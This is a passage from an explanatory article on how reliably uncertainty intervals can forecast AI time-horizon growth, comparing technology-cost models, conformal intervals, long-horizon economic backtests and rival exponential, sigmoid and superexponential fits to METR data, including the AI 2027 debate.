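No single series in these tests is long enough to check its own long-range intervals. Farmer and Lafond therefore assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in their growth rate and volatility. This lets them pool thousands of scaled errors and compare them with one distribution. They call the shared process a "bold assumption" and defend it by pointing to how well the pooled errors fit that distribution.

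From 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They estimated the growth rate and volatility from solar prices alone and took only θ from the pooled data on other technologies. But the pooled data also provides the reason to believe the 5%, because similar intervals had worked for transistors, polyester and dozens of other products. If solar panels are unusual, the interval could be wrong for them even if such intervals have good coverage across the whole group.

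AI forecasters use evidence from other technologies less rigorously. Sarma and colleagues support trend extrapolation partly by noting that similar methods have worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often such trends last. A pool of 53 technologies is better evidence, as long as AI time horizons behave like the technologies in it.

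### Do AI time horizons belong in that group?

Farmer and Lafond limited their study to unit costs because they had the data and could compare costs across technologies. Unlike a dollar per watt, a doubling of a time horizon may not mean the same thing at the start of a series as at the end. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The shocks in METR's record therefore mix changes in the pace of progress with changes in what a doubling requires.

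This is a difference of degree, since the cost data have similar defects. For example, the television sets in the sample improved greatly in quality while their prices fell. Two of the 51 series that Lafond and colleagues used, for milk and cars, measure performance instead of cost, but two are far too few to show that the method works for performance measures in general.

AI time horizons also grow much faster than anything in the pool. The 131-day doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) amounts to 2.8 doublings a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the cost data, halved in cost about 1.2 times a year, and no chemical's cost halved more than 0.2 times a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Extending their two fits of this relationship to 2.8 doublings a year gives a *K* of 1.2 or 2.1 doublings. This extrapolates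 far beyond the data, but it suggests that one doubling a year is not too high a guess for *K*. If *K* were 2.1, the 90% interval for five years ahead would extend about twelve doublings each way.

A unit cost falls when producers learn to make the same thing for less, but a time horizon can also rise because AI companies spend more on each model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress and the rest to additional computing power. Growth in computing power depends on budgets, chips and electricity, so it could slow even if researchers kept finding algorithmic improvements at the same rate. The cost of getting an AI system to do a fixed task would be a closer match to the technologies in the pool.

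METR's record is also less regular than a yearly price series. A line through the models that set new records can only rise or stay flat, while a price can move in either direction. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Such a gap can make steady progress look like a pause and then a jump. Measurement error similarly inflates *K*, because an overestimate for one model makes the next improvement look too small. Since the formula treats all of *K* as lasting shocks, it then overstates how fast forecast error grows with distance.

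The most serious doubt is whether the growth rate is constant. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October of that year. Growth across the five gaps between leading models sped up too, from 1.5 doublings a year at the start to 3.6 at the end. A change in the growth rate is the more natural explanation, though independent shocks around a fixed rate could also produce this pattern.

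A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, attributes much of the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. AI companies could increase this training quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicts that growth will return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of spending, though it says AI could instead speed up its own development. METR's measurements cannot yet distinguish between these outcomes, because they become unreliable above 16 hours.

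The backtests included technologies whose trends changed, so their errors reflect some breaks of this kind, but only at the frequency and size typical of mid-century chemicals and household goods. If changes in the growth rate are larger or more common in AI, intervals from the formula will be too narrow even with the right *K* and θ. Farmer and Lafond note that when the growth rate drifts, the mean squared error can grow faster than the square of the forecast distance.

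## Can an interval keep its coverage when it reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back?

The error formula for technology costs assumes that growth keeps the same average rate and that shocks follow a normal distribution. A forecaster who doubts both assumptions can instead use past forecast errors alone, making the interval wide enough to have contained most of them and expecting it to contain future errors about as often. However, this method requires past errors at the same forecast distance, and a short record has very few of those.

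### What past errors alone can promise

Suppose a forecaster has the sizes of *n* past errors, all from forecasts made in the same way at the same distance. The new interval extends as far each way as the *k*th smallest of them. If the next error is comparable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1, so the interval contains the outcome with probability

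$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Statisticians call this a conformal prediction interval. The widest finite one uses the largest past error (*k* = *n*), and its coverage is *n*/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing higher coverage without further assumptions would require an infinitely wide interval.

METR's record of about seven years contains seven separate one-year periods, but only three separate two-year periods and one five-year period. Even fewer periods can test a forecast if the forecaster needs the first few years to fit a trend, because those years produce no forecast errors.

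| Forecast distance | Separate periods in seven years | Highest guaranteed coverage | Same, if the first three years go to fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 2 years | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 years | 1 | 50% | no guarantee |

A guaranteed 80% interval for five years ahead needs four past five-year errors, which take 20 years to collect. A 90% interval needs nine errors and 45 years. Measuring more often doesn't help, because 84 monthly measurements cover only seven years, enough for one separate five-year period. Overlapping periods starting a year apart would raise the count to three, but each would share four of its five years with the next.

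The ceiling limits the coverage that the data can guarantee, but an interval's actual coverage may be higher. Doubling the interval's width would raise its coverage by an amount that depends on the shape of the error distribution, which can't be estimated from one past error. The guarantee is also an average over all the records the forecaster might have had, so coverage with any one record may be lower. Even if errors are independent, seven of them leave a 21% chance that the interval's actual coverage is below 80%. With a single past error, the actual coverage is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%.

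The formula for technology costs used the same seven years of data to give a 90% interval for five years ahead. The 40 percentage points above 50% come from the model, which treats a five-year change as the sum of five yearly changes of a kind already observed.

### When the future error is not like the past ones

"Comparable" here means that the errors are exchangeable, that is, every ordering of the same values, including the future error, is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but errors that tend to grow over time don't, and neither do errors from before and after a change in the growth rate.

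We cannot tell from METR's record whether this holds for AI. Growth was fastest over the latest of the five gaps between leading models, but if the five growth rates were exchangeable, the last would still be the largest one time in five.

If the real process gives every event a probability within δ of what some exchangeable process would give it, coverage is at least *n*/(*n* + 1) − δ. But nobody can estimate δ from one or two errors, and plausible changes can cause a large loss of coverage. For example, if the errors are normal and the next one comes from a distribution twice as wide as before, the coverage of the interval based on seven past errors falls from 87.5% to about 60%.

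*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows a similar loss in real data. The study tested 14 time-series foundation models, which are forecasting programs trained on large collections of series and then applied to new ones. It used the outcomes of some of the forecasts to correct the models' stated probabilities. When it took those forecasts at random from the whole period, the correction reduced the average calibration error by 67%. When it used the earliest fifth and tested the correction on later forecasts, as a real forecaster would have to, the reduction was only 37%. The study suggests that the random sample did better because it was more representative of the test period.

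Farmer and Lafond's pool of 53 technologies would raise the ceiling on coverage to 53/54, or 98%, at any forecast distance that all the records span, but only if AI were exchangeable with those technologies.

### How many outcomes it takes to check a label

A forecaster with a model can print any confidence level, whatever the ceiling. Checking the level afterwards takes more outcomes than most people would guess. Suppose the label says 90% and the true coverage is 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the difference four times out of five, the usual normal approximation requires

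$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 86$$

independent outcomes. If the label says 80% and the truth is 90%, the number is about 108. One series would take 430 years to supply 86 separate five-year outcomes.

Ten outcomes are nearly useless for checking whether a 90% interval has its stated coverage. An interval with true 90% coverage has a 7% chance of missing three or more of the ten, so a test at the 5% level can reject the label only after four or more misses. An interval with true coverage of 80% has only a 12% chance of missing that many, so a false 90% label on it would usually pass the test.

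### Intervals built for long averages

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed intervals for economic forecasts whose distance *h* is a large share of the record length *T*. They forecast the average of a variable, such as growth or inflation, over the next *h* periods. Their standard case uses data for 1947 to 2014 to forecast about 32 years ahead, so *h/T* is roughly 0.5.

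Decades of unusually fast or slow growth can change a thirty-year average, but a single recession hardly does, because good and bad years largely cancel out. Müller and Watson calculate that with 60 years of data, the uncertainty about average growth over the next 30 depends almost entirely on the strength of cycles longer than ten years. Shorter cycles help estimate that uncertainty only if a model correctly links them to the longer ones, and a wrong link would make the estimate misleading.

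They therefore reduce the data to the ordinary average and a few weighted averages that pick out slow movements. The weights follow cosine waves:

$$X_j \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi(t-\frac12)}{T}\right)x_t$$

For *j* = 1, the weights fall from positive at the start of the record to negative at the end, so *X*₁ compares the first half with the second. For *j* = 2, they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Each further wave is faster, with a period of 2*T*/*j*. Müller and Watson stop at 12 waves, which reduces 65 years of quarterly data from 260 numbers to 13. Using 24 waves would shorten their intervals by about 8% on average, but the model would also have to be right about faster cycles.

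Each of these averages combines many observations. By the central limit theorem, they and the future average are together approximately normal even if single observations are not. In the simplest case, growth fluctuates around a fixed mean and shocks to it soon fade. The interval is then

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{12}\, s\sqrt{\frac1h+\frac1T},$$

where *s* measures long-run variability, estimated from the cosine averages, and *t*₁₂ comes from a Student *t* distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. Multiplying the square root by *h*, to turn average growth into total growth, gives √(*h* + *h*²/*T*), the same growth of error with distance as in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

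Nobody knows how long shocks to growth last. Müller and Watson describe this with a parameter *d*. At *d* = 0, growth soon returns to its mean, and at *d* = 1 it follows a random walk and has no mean to return to. Shocks fade slowly at values in between, and at negative values a weak spell tends to follow a strong one. For US output per person since 1947, anything from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well. Inflation is more persistent, with a best fit of 0.65. If *d* were zero, the 67% interval for average inflation over 25 years would be 2.3% to 4.8%. Allowing for uncertainty about *d* widens it to between 0.3% and 4.8%.

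### Why Bayesian intervals can fall short, and the repair

That wider interval is Bayesian, with a prior that treats all values of *d* from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely. Such intervals have the stated coverage on average over the prior, but a real series has only one value of *d*, and for some values the coverage is lower. At an *h/T* of 0.5, the coverage of 67% intervals can drop to 55%, and that of 90% intervals to 81%.

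Müller and Watson fix this by adding outcomes to the Bayesian interval until its coverage is at least the stated level for every parameter value they allow. They search for the mix of values that is hardest to cover, called the least favourable distribution, and choose the additions that keep the expected length as small as possible. For average US growth per person over 25 years, the lower end of the 90% interval falls from 0.7% to −0.3% and the upper end stays at 3.0%, while the 67% interval hardly changes.

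Müller and Watson found that 90% intervals widened only to protect against every value of *d* had coverage as low as 84% in a wider family of processes. The hardest processes to cover combine strong short-lived noise with a slowly drifting mean. The noise makes the series look as if it always returns to the same level, which hides the drift that matters most over decades. Müller and Watson's final intervals protect against these processes too.

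Several assumptions remain:

- The way growth changes from one period to the next has stable statistical properties, and its slow movements belong to the chosen family.
- No single shock dominates the long-run average.
- The volatility of the series does not change greatly and for good.
- The record contains enough observations for the normal approximation to work.

Müller and Watson say that breaks of arbitrary size after the end of the data can undermine any forecast. In simulations modelled on the postwar US economy, their widened intervals mostly kept their coverage despite moderate breaks. They did worst when the volatility of lasting shocks changed, and in one such case the coverage of 90% intervals fell to 79%.

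Postwar economic data contain too few separate long periods for a real test, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data, forecasting each half-year from one year of observations. For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, they had 115 separate half-years. Nominal 90% intervals that assumed *d* = 0, the wrong persistence for this rate, covered 24% of outcomes. That was a much larger shortfall than with the Bayesian version, which covered 73%, or the widened one, which covered 85%.

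One of their examples has a ratio of exactly 1. From US growth per person in 1901–46, the simple formula with *d* = 0 gives a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% a year for the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%, well inside that interval. But the economy had become much calmer, and an interval based on postwar volatility would have run only from 1.3% to 2.4%. The first interval was so wide that it would have been of little use to a planner in 1946.

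### A test on 136 economic series

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested such methods on 136 annual series of roughly 150 years each. The series covered ten variables, including output growth, inflation and interest rates, for up to 18 countries. Lunsford and West fitted six models to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated this. One version always used the latest 48 years, and another used all the data up to that point.

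The tests used 68% intervals because outcomes outside a 90% or 95% interval are rare, so testing those intervals would have required even longer records. The table gives the median coverage across series for the methods that did best on at least one kind of variable. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the results. The first-order autoregression, AR(1), predicts each year's value from the previous year's, with a pull back to the mean. The method with unknown *d* is Müller and Watson's Bayesian method without the widening.

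| Years ahead | *h/T* for 48-year fits | Returning variables: AR(1) | Returning variables: unknown *d* | Persistent variables: random walk | Persistent variables: unknown *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 70% (61–80%) | 73% (66–80%) | 70% (58–77%) | 56% (45–66%) |
| 25 | 0.5 | 66% (53–78%) | 67% (55–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 39% (27–56%) |
| 50 | 1.0 | 54% (28–80%) | 58% (32–81%) | 78% (44–89%) | 33% (26–52%) |

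Returning variables, such as growth and inflation, tend to go back to a mean, while persistent ones, such as interest rates and exchange rates, can stay away from it for decades. Lunsford and West judge the best method for each group reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but they found no well-calibrated model for either group at 50 years. They again report reasonable calibration at 10 and 25 years in the 2026 version of the paper, which has also appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics*. The coverage rates in the table come from the 2024 version.

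No method worked for both groups. The random walk suited interest rates, but for returning variables its 68% intervals contained the outcome 95% to 100% of the time. At 50 years they were about 24 times as wide as those of the simplest model, which treats each year's value as an independent draw around a fixed mean. The simplest model's intervals contained the outcome too rarely. Their median coverage was 50%, 42% and 27% at the three distances for returning variables, and 13% or less for persistent ones.

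The model's failure matters for technology forecasts because Farmer and Lafond's formula makes the same basic assumption, that yearly growth varies independently around a fixed mean. At 10 years, the model did about as well as the better ones only for variables with little persistence, such as output growth.

Lunsford and West sorted the variables using persistence estimates from the whole period. Someone forecasting in 1919 would have had to guess which group a variable belonged to. The method with unknown *d* is meant to avoid this guess, but at 25 years its median coverage for persistent variables was only 39%. Müller and Watson's widened intervals might have done better, but this test did not include them.

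The 50-year result is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Each series had at most ten non-overlapping forecasts at 10 years ahead, four at 25 and two at 50. With two independent outcomes, a perfect 68% interval would contain both 46% of the time, only one 44% and neither 10%, so coverage at 50 years would vary widely between series even for a perfect method. Having 136 series helps less than it would if they were independent, because the same wars and inflations affected many of the countries. The drop in median coverage for returning variables is harder to explain by chance. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that an interval can keep its coverage this far ahead.

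The ratios in the table also apply only to the fits on the latest 48 years. In the version with growing records, they fell to about 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5 by the last forecasts. The reported coverage rates combine both versions, so the 50-year failures come from forecasts with ratios between 0.5 and 1.

### The same ratios for AI

With a seven-year record, ratios of forecast horizon to record length of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 correspond to forecasts about 1.5, 3.5 and 7 years ahead. Kwa and colleagues' forecast for month-long tasks has a ratio near 0.7. That places it between the 25-year tests, in which some methods did reasonably well, and the 50-year tests, in which none did.

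Comparing ratios instead of years has some justification. In Müller and Watson's theory, coverage depends on the ratio of forecast horizon to record length (*h/T*) and on the persistence of shocks, whatever the unit of time. They relied on this when they used half-year forecasts of daily interest rates to test a method meant for decades.

But they had 260 observations in each case, and METR's record has only a dozen or so leading models at irregular dates. Seven yearly values allow at most six cosine averages, while Lunsford and West used eight for 48 years of data. With so few observations, there is little reason to trust the normal approximation, and it is almost impossible to estimate how persistent growth is. A forecaster could not tell whether AI progress persists like output growth or like interest rates, and the economic tests show that this choice can halve the interval's coverage.

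The economic series also come mostly from countries that are rich today, and their growth rates had settled into a fairly narrow range long ago. AI's growth depends on budgets and training methods that have changed within a few years. The ratios are a useful warning about forecasting far ahead, but they don't give a coverage figure for AI. They are even less informative about the 80% and 90% intervals that AI forecasters usually publish, because the tests used 68% intervals.

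### Forecasting models trained on many series

Time-series foundation models have plenty of training examples, yet their calibration also gets worse the further ahead they forecast. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured the average gap between a stated quantile level and the share of outcomes that fell below that quantile. Across the datasets with short, medium and long tasks, the gap was 7.3 percentage points for tasks of about 49 steps, 12.5 points for 491 steps and 14.4 points for 737. Pooling all the steps of a forecast before measuring the gap makes the long tasks look better, at 9.7 points, because intervals too wide at some steps offset intervals too narrow at others.

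The earlier *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results. It tested five such models on six datasets and, on several of the datasets, found pooled gaps close to or below five points even 64 steps ahead. The two studies are compatible, since 64 steps is a short forecast in the later study. Both measure distance in steps, so their results cannot be converted to values of *h/T*.

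Adler and colleagues also found a cause of overconfidence. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so to reach further they treat their own forecasts as data and continue from there. All of these models were overconfident in long-range forecasts, and more so when they advanced fewer steps at a time. Two models that could produce the whole forecast at once were usually better calibrated.

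Monthly patent counts come closest of the six datasets to a record of technological progress. They were also the only dataset on which every method Adler and colleagues tested was overconfident, including two conventional methods that were too cautious elsewhere.

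## What if several growth curves fit the past equally well?

Forecasters who calculate an interval around a trend line assume the shape of the trend, but METR's record is too short and noisy to establish that shape. They start choosing it when they decide which years of data to use, before they pick a curve.

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for AI time horizons over three periods, starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and shows when it would reach a month of human work (about five doublings) and a year (about 8.6).

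| Data used | Doubling time | One-month time horizon | One-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

METR's 95% interval for the 2023 figure contains neither of the other two estimates. For month-long tasks, that interval spans about nine months, from May 2027 to February 2028, but changing the starting year moves the date by 17 months. The gap between the forecasts widens with each further doubling and reaches two and a half years for year-long tasks.

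A forecaster who fits a trend to data from 2024 onward assumes that the pace changed around then and will stay at its new level. One who uses data from 2019 onward assumes that the recent speed-up will average out. Both are assumptions about how AI progress works, and a regression can't test them because the forecaster chooses the period before running it. The longer series also combines results from two task suites, because METR never reran GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks and their values come from the old suite.

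New measurements distinguish between the lines only slowly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Extended to that date, the three lines give time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's range for the model, 5 to 66 hours, includes all three.

### Four curves through the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further and lets the shape of the trend vary. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. The reanalysis then assumes that average ability follows one of four curves over time:

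- A straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons.
- A quadratic, which accelerates. Time horizons then grow faster than exponentially, or superexponentially.
- A power law, which can bend either way. Fitted to METR's data, it bends upwards.
- An S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

The reanalyst compared the four versions by having each one predict each result from all the other results, then adding up the log scores. The totals differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.067 for all four. But their forecasts for a 50% time horizon differ by years.

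| Curve | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The one-month dates are later than METR's own figures imply, probably because the reanalysis defines a month as about 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours.

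Each interval in the table holds only if its curve is right. For 125-year tasks, the straight line's interval is 28 months wide. A range from the earliest date under the quadratic to the latest under the straight line would be 63 months wide, and it would still leave out the S-curve, which in most cases never reaches tasks that long.

The choice of curve affects the forecast more than a large disagreement about the present level of ability does. The reanalysis distinguishes between an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second definition gives time horizons about a tenth as long, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. The size of this gap is disputed: a statistician who works with METR used the second definition and got time horizons about twice as long as METR's. Yet switching between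 the definitions moves the date when the straight line reaches 125-year tasks by only 20 months, because it lowers past and future time horizons alike. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves that date by 34 to 44 months.

The nearly equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the curves fit equally well. The reanalysis lets each AI model's ability depart from the curve, so a prediction of one GPT-5 result can be based on GPT-5's results on other tasks, and the curve's shape hardly affects it. A stricter test would leave out the newest models entirely and predict their results from the older ones, but it would have only a few outcomes to score.

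Thomas Kwa of METR, first author on the 2025 time horizons paper, objected that the reanalysis had ignored data from before 2023. He expected most of the curves to fit the full record badly, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best. When the reanalyst added the earlier models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. However, with those models included, the trend has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

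The comparison lacks one of the most plausible candidates, a trend made of two straight lines that meet around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Such a trend could follow the kink. The reanalyst thought it looked better than a single line on METR's original charts, but did not fit it to the full data because the computation takes so long. Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration in 2024 also suggests this shape.

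### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 leading models:

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$$

Here γ is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *tₘ* is the midpoint, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and begins to flatten. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid but reported a midpoint far in the future.

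Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each group measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. On that scale, missing by a factor of two is an error of a couple of seconds for GPT-2 but more than an hour for GPT-5, so the few newest models determine almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues also had more recent data than the 2025 paper.

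The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because only their curve was chosen to minimise squared error. They also measured both errors on the data used for fitting.

Their paper does not state the ceiling, but the midpoint gives a rough estimate. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out shortly before and after June 2025, with time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old task suite. If the curve was at half its ceiling then, the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

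Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level on the same suite, at 289 minutes. The paper's dataset does not include this model, which Anthropic released five days after the last one in the dataset. The interval for Opus 4.5, 110 to 1,268 minutes, is too wide to refute the ceiling. METR's 2026 measurements of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview are harder to reconcile with it.

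These later figures come from the new suite, so the comparison isn't exact. But the ceiling in this fit was almost certainly too low. Even if it rose by 55%, as GPT-5's time horizon did when METR changed suites, it would be about five hours, at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6.

The failure of one sigmoid says little about sigmoids with higher ceilings. Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from the exponential it starts out as:

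$$\frac{\text{sigmoid}}{\text{exponential}} = 1 - \frac{h}{\gamma}$$

When the time horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. At half the ceiling, it is lower by a factor of two, which is about as far as METR's intervals often extend in each direction. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Forecasters therefore can't locate the ceiling from early data, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be compatible with everything METR had measured by mid-2026.

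Ge and colleagues also propose a two-part model, which gives a reason for the slowdown:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

In this formula, *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Both follow sigmoids, and *r* is included only for models trained this way. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, further gains in base ability were already getting harder when reasoning training arrived and kept the overall trend going.

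Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version in which several technologies, each following a sigmoid, multiply together. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to the number of technologies. It then slows each time one of them passes its midpoint, and stops after the last. A long exponential trend therefore requires new technologies to keep arriving, so they interpret METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but see no guarantee of more.

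This hypothesis is more useful than the single sigmoid because it can account for both a speed-up and a later slowdown, but the evidence for it is thin. The version with sigmoids fitted the time horizons much better than a version with exponentials, with mean squared errors of 204 and 2,875, but again only on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

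The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar values until about July 2026. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, just before the two curves would have separated. METR's revision of November 2026 shows exponential growth, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026. But the tasks changed, so the revision doesn't simply continue the series that Ge and colleagues fitted.

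### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite assumption in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of the models behind it forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the level a superhuman coder would need, and assigns nearly half the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

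The group published no equation for this curve, so the blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one. Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

$$t_n = T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

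As *n* grows, (1 − α)*ⁿ* shrinks to zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only

$$t_\infty = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}.$$

The central estimates in *AI 2027* were *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Solving the series for *n* gives the whole curve, starting from a time horizon *H*₀:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

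With α = 0.1, *c* is about 6.6. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that has the same starting point and first doubling time. It leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

| Months from start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
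| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The two curves differ by about 20% after one year, far less than the error in a typical METR measurement, but by a factor of about 150 after three years.

Neither the starting value *H*₀ nor the target appears in *T*₀/α. As titotal points out, a curve that started at a nanosecond would still reach a trillion years within 45 months. A Reddit user had changed the simulation's starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

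The superexponential curve also makes the forecast much less sensitive to how capable a superhuman coder has to be. The two main forecasters put the required time horizon at 1.5 months and 10 years, a factor of 80 apart. Reaching the higher target would take 28 months longer than reaching the lower one on an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but less than eight months longer on the superexponential curve.

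Halving α doubles the wait until the time horizon becomes infinite, but the original model fixed α at 10% in every simulation. titotal fitted the same curve to METR's 11 data points and got an α of 8.4%, with an infinite time horizon by 2030. They then fitted another curve with three parameters, which also accelerates but never reaches infinity. It matched the data about equally well but gave a time horizon of a few months for 2030.

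The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data had the same problem. It tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior because the data contained almost no information about it.

### The arguments for expecting acceleration

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agree that many curves fit the past. They also say the apparent acceleration in METR's data is little evidence for their curve. They rely instead on two conceptual arguments, and say they should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than their original 45%.

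One argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the definition of a time horizon, which is based on how long people need for a task. An AI that could do everything human experts can, on tasks of every length and with at least 80% success, would have an infinite 80% time horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, time horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument in 2025.

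titotal finds an infinite time horizon implausible, because it would seem to require an AI that can complete tasks of unlimited difficulty. Lifland replies that the AI only has to match people, who also fail at some very long tasks. He adds a condition that METR doesn't use, under which the AI must work as fast as a person and with a proportionate share of computing power. Longer tasks then give the AI more time and computing power too, so its success rate might level off above 80% or even rise with task length. He considers a finite but enormous time horizon less likely, though possible.

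Lifland's definition makes the infinity less strange, but the argument still gives no date. It shows only that growth must speed up at some point if such an AI arrives. Lifland acknowledges that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then, although he expects the change to be visible earlier. The argument doesn't imply that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or that α is 10%.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that time horizons can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence stay finite. It also shows that growth doesn't have to become infinite when AI improves AI. Growth becomes infinite within a finite time only if rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. If each round takes some minimum time, growth can be superexponential and still be finite at every date.

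The other argument is that later doublings in task length should be easier because they depend on more general skills. Lifland thinks that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes, which an AI can apply to many kinds of long task. titotal expects later doublings to be harder for language models, because these models learn from examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long ones.

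There is little evidence on whether doublings become steadily easier on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is nearly straight above half an hour, so it shows no sign of this effect. But their data end at about a day of work, and Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at weeks or months.

Lifland also estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied an α of about 7%, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. By his estimates, a constant 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. He calls this weak evidence but says there is hardly any other.

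### Repairs to the model

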